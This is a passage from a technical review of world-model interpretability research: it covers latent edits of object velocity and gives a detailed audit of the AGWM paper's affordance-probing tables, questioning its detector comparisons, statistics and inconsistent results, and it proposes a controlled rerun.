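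They also fitted a linear formula that uses the objects' current state and the requested change in velocity to compute how much to add along each direction. The edit therefore needs no donor latent at test time.

To pass, the 12-step rollout had to show the requested velocity, leave the other quantities unchanged at the moment of the edit, and stay close to the simulator's trajectory. It also had to be physically plausible. To check this, Liu and Chen put each predicted state into the simulator, advanced it one step and compared the result with the model's next prediction. They also checked for overlapping objects and objects outside the walls.

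Edits in one or two dimensions failed, which is why the study settled on four. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models, requiring at least 80% of rollouts to pass both with and without a collision in the original trajectory:

| New model | Passed, no collision | Passed, with collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

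Two of the three models met the replication rule set in advance. Random edits of equal size did not meet it in any model, and edits aimed at the wrong object or made at the wrong time did not reproduce the effect either. The same four directions also worked for changing an object's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although Liu and Chen had fitted them only to changes in one component. About 90% of those rollouts passed.

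The position edits show why these controls matter. They passed the basic rollout test in all three models used for development, but so did random edits and no edit. The largest shift was only 0.20, in a world where each object is 0.50 across, and the test was too lenient to show whether a model had registered the shift.

The success with velocity may depend on the training data. Half of the trajectories in each update contained an altered velocity, so the model had been trained on the kind of change that the edit was meant to produce. Most world models are trained on ordinary recordings, but the study did not test its four-dimensional edits on a model trained only on unaltered trajectories.

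Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the edit through the rollout. After one step, the model's own update had moved most of the change in the latent out of the original four dimensions, which still contained only 0.8% to 13.7% of it, measured by squared length. A linear approximation of the update, recomputed for each trajectory, predicted four new directions that contained 87% to 97% of the change. Restarting the rollout from this approximation kept more than 85% of the improvement due to the original edit in most of the models tested. An LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, gave similar results with a six-dimensional edit.

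In the key example, a probe fitted to latents at one moment may therefore fail to detect an edit one step later, even if the edit still works. Whether the door opens is a more reliable measure than whether the probe still outputs "key held".

### Motion, contact and affordances

None of these four studies tests a discrete affordance. Zhang shifted IRIS along directions for positions and the score, the V-JEPA 2 study removed the direction of motion, and the carrier study changed velocities. The event study comes closest to a discrete change, because two objects either touch or they don't, but its models have no agent whose options could change. IRIS and DIAMOND take actions as input, but Zhang did not test whether an edit changes what an action achieves. The carrier model also has an action input, but it was zero throughout. Earlier edits to Othello-GPT's board representation are closer to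 an affordance test, because they changed which moves the network predicted as legal.

The carrier design would need few changes to work for the key game. An experimenter would collect the differences between latents with and without the key and find the directions that summarise them. They would then edit a no-key latent once, while the agent is still several steps from the door, and roll out the walk and "unlock". The unedited latent should fall below the pass mark, which is easy to arrange because the door either opens or stays closed.

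## Auditing a published result: the AGWM probing tables

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a linear probe, a counterfactual gap and an MSE ratio to test whether world models register affordance changes. In their most striking result, from the survival game Craftax, a linear probe on a plain RSSM detected 2.5% of the events, while the event classifier in their own model, AGWM, detected 98.6%. They conclude that the hidden state of an ordinary world model has too little capacity to represent the affordance structure of such a game. These scores can't support that conclusion, because they come from different kinds of detector with different inputs. Some of AGWM's other results are more promising, though several of the paper's tables are inconsistent with each other.

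### Three models and eight games

All three models use the same encoder, decoder and GRU memory of 512 numbers. The plain RSSM learns only from observations and actions. A classifier-only version (called SC-Only in the paper) adds an MLP that estimates whether the agent's action will change the affordance set. AGWM has this classifier and an affordance graph, which lists a game's milestones and the links between them as a vector of bits.

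In KeyDungeon the vector has 14 bits. The five milestones are finding the key, picking it up, reaching the door, unlocking it and reaching the goal. Each has one bit for whether the agent has achieved it and another for whether its prerequisites hold. The last four bits stand for the links between milestones. Craftax has 15 milestones and 30 links, so its vector has 60 bits.

AGWM predicts a step as follows:

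1. A linear layer turns the current affordance vector into 64 numbers.
2. The classifier takes these numbers, the memory h and the action, and estimates whether an event will occur.
3. Another MLP predicts the next affordance vector from the same inputs. Any bit that is already 1 stays 1.
4. The decoder uses the predicted vector to help produce the next observation.

Before a rollout, AGWM's vector comes from rules the researchers wrote for each game. During the rollout, AGWM feeds its own predicted vector back in. The training labels come directly from the game's internal state, so AGWM and the classifier-only model both learn from information the plain RSSM never receives.

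The graph can't represent a lost affordance because bits can't switch off, even though Zhang and colleagues count an action becoming impossible as an event. In Crafter, some actions require a nearby table or wood in the inventory, according to *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the environment. The agent can therefore lose an affordance by walking away from the table or spending its wood, and AGWM's labels don't record these losses.

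It is also unclear what counts as one event. In one place the paper says KeyDungeon has a single event per episode, but in another it counts both the pickup and the unlocking as events.

### Where AGWM predicts better and worse

Zhang and colleagues measured prediction error by giving each model ten real observations and having it predict the next eight. The figures are average squared errors, multiplied by 1,000. Depth is the length of the longest chain of events in which each event makes the next possible.

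| Game | Depth | What an event changes in the observation | Plain RSSM | AGWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon | 1 | the key disappears or the door opens | 10.64 | 5.63 |
| Forage | 1 | an item disappears | 11.58 | 6.95 |
| Harvest | 1 | an item disappears | 263.4 | 21.19 |
| Relay | 3 | one item fades and the next lights up | 621.3 | 6.11 |
| Cascade | 4 | one item fades and the next lights up | 205.6 | 16.78 |
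| MiniHack | 2 | the inventory changes | 1,496.2 | 1,021.2 |
| Crafter | 3 | a small icon changes | 5.07 | 5.56 |
| Craftax | 4 | some entries in a list of numbers change | 0.0041 | 0.0894 |

AGWM has a lower error than the plain model in all five games with large visible changes, by a factor of 102 in Relay. Its error is about 10% higher in Crafter and 22 times higher in Craftax. Zhang and colleagues reasonably attribute the Crafter result to the icon's small size.

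AGWM's worse result in Craftax may not be real. The error there is the distance between 256-dimensional embeddings rather than between observations, so it depends on the scale of each model's embeddings. The same problem affects AGWM's advantage in MiniHack, where the error is also measured in an embedding space.

For event detection, the probe on the plain RSSM scored 0% in KeyDungeon, Crafter and MiniHack, compared with the 2.5% in Craftax. AGWM's classifier also scored 0% in Crafter, where the classifier-only model averaged 24.2%. The other measures cover three games:

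| Measure | Game | Plain RSSM | Classifier-only | AGWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance accuracy | KeyDungeon | 87.4% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| | Crafter | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Craftax | 90.8% | 89.7% | 99.6% |
| Counterfactual gap | KeyDungeon | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| | Crafter | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| | Craftax | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| SC MSE ratio | KeyDungeon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| | Crafter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
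| | Craftax | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.27 |

Affordance accuracy is the share of bits in the next affordance vector that the model predicts correctly.

### Different detectors for different models

Zhang and colleagues call their detection score accuracy, but it must be recall. If events make up 5 to 15% of steps, a detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of at least 85%, not 0%. They also report no false-alarm rate, even though a detector that flagged every step would have 100% recall.

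The detectors differ in nearly every way that affects recall. For the plain RSSM, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the frozen hidden state. For the other two models, they used the MLP classifiers trained jointly with the world model. Those classifiers receive the action as a separate input, and AGWM's also receives the affordance vector. The classifiers were trained with an event weight of 5, but the paper gives no weight for the probe. As the worked example on rare events showed, a difference in weight alone could account for a large difference in recall.

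Training with labels can also change the latents. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained the encoders of Craftax and MiniHack agents to predict which actions were valid. The correlation between the features of states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. These were agents rather than world models, but AGWM's classifier could have a similar effect on its latents. A fair comparison would therefore need a plain RSSM also trained on the labels.

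A classifier may also be able to detect most events from the action alone. Zhang and colleagues built KeyDungeon on MiniGrid, a set of simple gridworlds, and both have seven actions. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) lists MiniGrid's as left, right, forward, pickup, drop, toggle and done. If KeyDungeon uses the same seven, an expert will use "pickup" mostly at the key and "toggle" mostly at the door.

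This shortcut would also work with unfamiliar keys and doors, because "pickup" is the same action whatever the colour of the key. AGWM's classifier detected 90.9% of events in KeyDungeon levels with new colour rules and 100% in levels with a new kind of chain. Zhang and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the graph has learned general rules, but the shortcut could also explain them. They did not run the other two models on these levels, so there is nothing to compare the scores with.

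The shortcut also makes the plain model's 0% in KeyDungeon more puzzling. The GRU takes the current action as input, so its hidden state should contain some trace of the action, and we might expect a linear probe to find at least a few events from that trace. Fitting the same kind of probe to predict the action would be a useful positive control. If that probe also failed, the fitting procedure would be a likely cause of the 0%.

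### Whether the hidden state has too little room

Zhang and colleagues argue that the plain RSSM fails in Craftax because its hidden state can't hold four tiers of prerequisites at once. But the Craftax graph has 60 bits and the hidden state has 512 numbers, so each bit could have its own number. AGWM's own graph encoder fits the 60 bits into 64 numbers.

The plain model scored 0% in KeyDungeon, which has a depth of 1, and its best result was 2.5% in Craftax, which has a depth of 4. If depth were the problem, it should have done best in the shallow games.

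Crafter and Craftax are also much more alike than their depths suggest. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes two games, the full Craftax, with 8,268 input values and 43 actions, and Craftax-Classic, with 1,345 input values and 17 actions. Zhang and colleagues give the Craftax-Classic numbers for their "Craftax". Craftax-Classic reimplements Crafter and copies its rules as closely as possible. AGWM's detection scores of 0% in Crafter and 98.6% in Craftax therefore come from nearly the same game, presented as images in Crafter and as symbols in Craftax. This difference in input is a more likely explanation for the gap in scores than the depth of the game, although the two tests also use different graphs.

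The symbolic input includes the agent's inventory, so the hidden state doesn't have to carry it over from earlier steps. A probe on the 1,345 input values would show how much of the detection task requires memory. If the hidden state does lose this information, it may be because keeping it does little to reduce the training loss, as Tan and colleagues found for touch and stiffness in POKEWORLD.

### Perfect accuracy with no events detected

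In Crafter, the plain RSSM and AGWM both have an affordance accuracy of 100.0% and a detection score of 0%. Copying the current vector explains most of that accuracy, but it should still fall slightly short of 100.0%. An event must change at least one of the 38 bits, so if events make up 5% of steps, copying scores at most

1 − 0.05/38 = 99.87%

which rounds to 99.9%. To round to 100.0%, events would have to occur on fewer than about 1.9% of steps, well below the range that Zhang and colleagues give. Alternatively, AGWM's graph predictor may have caught changes that its classifier missed, since the two are separate networks. In that case the 0% would be a fact about the classifier and not about what AGWM can predict.

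In Craftax, AGWM's 99.6% may be no better than copying the current vector. If events make up 5% of steps and each changes two of the 60 bits, copying scores 99.8%. AGWM receives the current vector as input, so it can copy it, whereas the plain RSSM has to infer all 60 bits. This difference in inputs could explain much of the gap between the RSSM's 90.8% and AGWM's 99.6%.

The plain model's accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.0 across three separately trained networks in all three games. Results from networks with different random starts rarely match this closely. One possible explanation is that the detector did not use the latent and always predicted the most common value of each bit.

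### How many events there were

Some detection scores appear to depend on very few events. Zhang and colleagues do not give the counts, but the percentages allow a guess.

For the classifier-only model in Crafter, they report a mean of 24.2%, a standard deviation of 22.7 points over three runs, and a score of 54.5% for the best run. The other two runs must then have scored about 18.2% and 0%. (This assumes a standard deviation that divides by three rather than two, but no set of three scores fits the other formula.) All three scores are elevenths:

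| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected, out of 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| Score | 54.5% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 22.7 points |

The 90.9% for KeyDungeon's new colour rules likewise fits 10 out of 11.

This is an inference, and other totals are possible. For example, 12, 4 and 0 out of 22 would give the same Crafter scores. So would 60, 20 and 0 out of 110, but all three counts would have to be multiples of ten by chance. One reason to doubt the inference is that Zhang and colleagues describe test sets of 100 to 200 recordings. In the 100 human games reported in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, every player placed a table, which AGWM counts as an event, so a full test set of similar games would contain at least 100 events. However, the detection test may have used only short stretches of the recordings, which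 would contain fewer events.

If there were 11 events, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 62% to 98% with 10 detections and 0% to 26% with none. Even detecting all 11 would be compatible with a true recall of 74%. With so few events, the Crafter results can't establish that adding the graph made detection worse, particularly since one of the three classifier-only runs also detected nothing.

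Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier-only model sometimes detects events that are not real affordance changes, and that AGWM avoids this. But false detections can't raise recall, so they can't explain the higher score.

### Interpreting the gap and the ratio

In KeyDungeon, AGWM's counterfactual gap is 20.5 times the plain model's. Zhang and colleagues measured it between predicted observations, so the units are at least the same for both. They did not compare it with the gap in the real game. For the illustrative key used earlier, a 6×6 sprite whose three colour channels change by 0.8, the correct gap between "pick up" and "wait" would be

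√(36 × 3 × 0.8²) ≈ 8.3

A gap of 1.64 is about a fifth of that, the same as fully changing only one or two pixels. AGWM may therefore respond much more than the plain RSSM and still fall well short of drawing the pickup. The real sprite may be smaller or fainter, which would make AGWM's response look better. The paper also doesn't compare gaps with and without the key, so a model in which every attempt to unlock succeeds could score just as well.

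The paper gives no formula for the SC MSE ratio, but the gap suggests what it compares. A KeyDungeon image has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 colour values. If a plain RSSM with an average squared error of 0.01064 changes its prediction by 0.08 in total, its error can change by at most about 2%. Its ratio of 1.00 is therefore consistent with comparing predictions from the right and wrong actions, in which case higher is indeed better. AGWM's 1.12 is also consistent with this reading, given its larger gap. If the ratio instead compares event steps with other steps, AGWM's error is 12% higher on event steps.

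The Craftax ratio is inconclusive under either reading. AGWM's mean is 1.27 with a standard deviation of 0.26 over three runs, so the true ratio could easily be 1.

### Tables that disagree

Two of the plain model's reported errors on MiniHack are inconsistent as described. Its squared error, multiplied by 1,000 as before, is 17,564.8 at step 8 and averages 1,496.2 over all eight steps. Even if the error at the other seven steps were zero, the average would be 17,564.8/8, or about 2,196. The step-8 error has no standard deviation, so perhaps it comes from one run while the average covers three. Zhang and colleagues use the step-8 error to say that the plain model's predictions became 73.7 times worse over the rollout, compared with 5.5 times for AGWM.

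Several other results change from one part of the paper to another:

| Result | Main comparison | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon error, plain RSSM | 10.64 | 9.19 (graph tests), 12.26 (data-size test) |
| KeyDungeon error, AGWM | 5.63 | 5.23 (graph tests), 12.41 (data-size test) |
| Craftax, step-8 error / step-1 error, plain RSSM | about 1.0 | 51.4 |
| Craftax, step-8 error / step-1 error, AGWM | about 1.05 | 1.10 and 1.57 |
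| Craftax affordance accuracy, AGWM | 99.6% | 94.0% |

The first two rows matter most. AGWM halves the error in KeyDungeon in the main comparison, but it has no advantage in the experiment on data size with all the data. That experiment used at most 112 sequences, while the paper elsewhere describes 500 training recordings per game, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. It can't easily explain why AGWM's advantage would disappear, because Zhang and colleagues say the advantage grows when data are scarce.

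Zhang and colleagues use two different ratios for the plain model. They use a ratio of about 1.0 to explain why prediction error reveals little about Craftax, and a ratio of 51.4 to show that their rule that bits never switch off is essential. An appendix caption distinguishes a "prior architecture" from the current one, so the tables may combine results from different versions of the model.

The evidence for that rule is also weaker than it looks. Without the rule, the ratio for the model with a graph averaged 136.3 over three runs, worse than the plain RSSM's 51.4. But the standard deviation was 176.0, so one run must have been near 385 and the other two must have averaged about 12. The typical run without the rule may therefore have done better than the plain RSSM. The rule does seem to prevent occasional very high ratios, since all three runs with it stayed near 1.10.

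### What the graph adds

AGWM's gains in games with visible events are large enough to take seriously. It makes sense that predicting the next affordance vector would help, because it gives the decoder information about which item should disappear or light up. The size of the gains is less certain, because the results for Forage, Harvest, Relay and Cascade have no standard deviations and so may come from single runs.

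The plain model may also have failed to train properly in some of these games. Harvest is Forage with two more items, yet the plain model's error is 23 times higher there. In Relay, its error is 0.62 before multiplying by 1,000. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is worse than predicting a uniform mid-grey image, which has an error of at most 0.25. More training runs would show whether AGWM's 102-fold advantage in Relay comes from the graph or from a badly trained baseline.

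The most informative experiment took one trained AGWM and changed the affordance vector it received in KeyDungeon:

| Vector used in the rollout | Error × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| True vector at each step | 4.95 |
| AGWM's own predictions | 5.23 |
| Vector frozen at the start of the rollout | 5.76 |
| All zeros | 19.54 |
| Plain RSSM, with no vector | 9.19 |

Replacing the plain RSSM with AGWM and a frozen vector lowers the error by 3.43. Letting AGWM update the vector lowers it by another 0.53. About 87% of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on tracking changes during the rollout. It could come from the correct starting vector or from what the model learned from the labels.

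This comparison may understate the value of tracking, because many short rollouts contain no event. If events occur independently on 5% of steps, two thirds of eight-step rollouts have none, and the frozen vector is correct throughout those rollouts. Scoring only rollouts that contain an event would show the value of tracking more clearly.

The high error with zeros may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the wrong affordances. A test on new rules supports this, because an outdated vector that looked familiar but was wrong for those rules did nearly as well as the correct one. From step 1 to step 8, the error grew by a factor of 6.06 with zeros, 1.17 with the outdated vector, and 1.12 with the correct vector.

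In the data-size experiment, the plain RSSM had an error of 16.64 with the smallest training set, compared with 14.94 for AGWM and 14.76 for the classifier-only model. If that small improvement is real, it probably comes from the event labels, because the classifier-only model did just as well without a graph.

### A rerun with the same probe on every model

The central claim is testable at modest cost. Zhang and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics card, and fitting new probes to the existing models would take little extra computing. The rerun should also include a fourth model, which separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the graph input:

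| Model | Labels used in training | Receives the affordance vector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RSSM | none | no |
| Classifier-only | events | no |
| RSSM that predicts the graph (new) | affordance vector | no |
| AGWM | events and affordance vector | yes |

The detection test would then go as follows:

1. Freeze all four models and store h after it has taken in the action but before it receives the next observation.
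2. Fit a linear probe and an MLP with 256 hidden units to each model, with the same event weight of 5 and the same penalty search.
3. Repeat this with three sets of inputs: h alone, h with the action, and h with the action and the true affordance vector.
4. Fit the same probes to the action alone, to the action with the affordance vector, to the raw observation with the action, and to the h of an untrained RSSM.
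5. Choose each cut-off on validation episodes to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, then report recall, precision, AUROC and the number of events on new episodes.

The third step is necessary because AGWM receives the affordance vector separately and may not keep a copy in h. A probe on h alone could therefore make AGWM look worse than it is.

About 400 independent events per game would keep the margin of error on recall within five percentage points. Collecting enough events needs special attention in the later tiers of Crafter, because even human experts made an iron pickaxe in only 26 of 100 games. Training each model five or more times and reporting each run's score separately would show whether a single run dominates an average.

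The labels should come from the actual preconditions of each action. Zabounidis and colleagues do this by computing action validity from the game's symbolic state, so an action can become invalid again. The recordings used to train and test the world models should both include failed attempts. In Crafter and Craftax-Classic, the agent can try any action at any time, and an action whose prerequisites aren't met does nothing, so a scripted agent can produce as many failed attempts as needed.

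One could separate depth from visibility by running Craftax-Classic with images and with symbols, using the same graph and the same episodes. Matthews and colleagues provide both versions. Their simulator also exposes its complete state as a single object, so it is easy to copy a state and try two actions from it. Comparing the results would give the correct counterfactual gap, both with and without the prerequisite. For prediction error, all models should predict in the same units, either pixels or the original symbols, with separate scores for event steps and for the parts of the observation that should change.

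If the plain RSSM matches AGWM once its probe has the same inputs and weighting, the difference between 2.5% and 98.6% came mostly from the detectors. If a probe given only the action and the affordance vector reaches 98%, AGWM's score in Craftax is not evidence about what its latent encodes. If the plain RSSM still fails but the new RSSM trained to predict the graph succeeds, 512 numbers were enough to encode the information, and the plain model's training didn't push it to do so.

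The explanation Zhang and colleagues prefer makes a more specific prediction. The RSSM that predicts the graph should also fail in deep games, and enlarging its memory from 512 to 1,024 or 2,048 numbers should help more in those games than in shallow ones.
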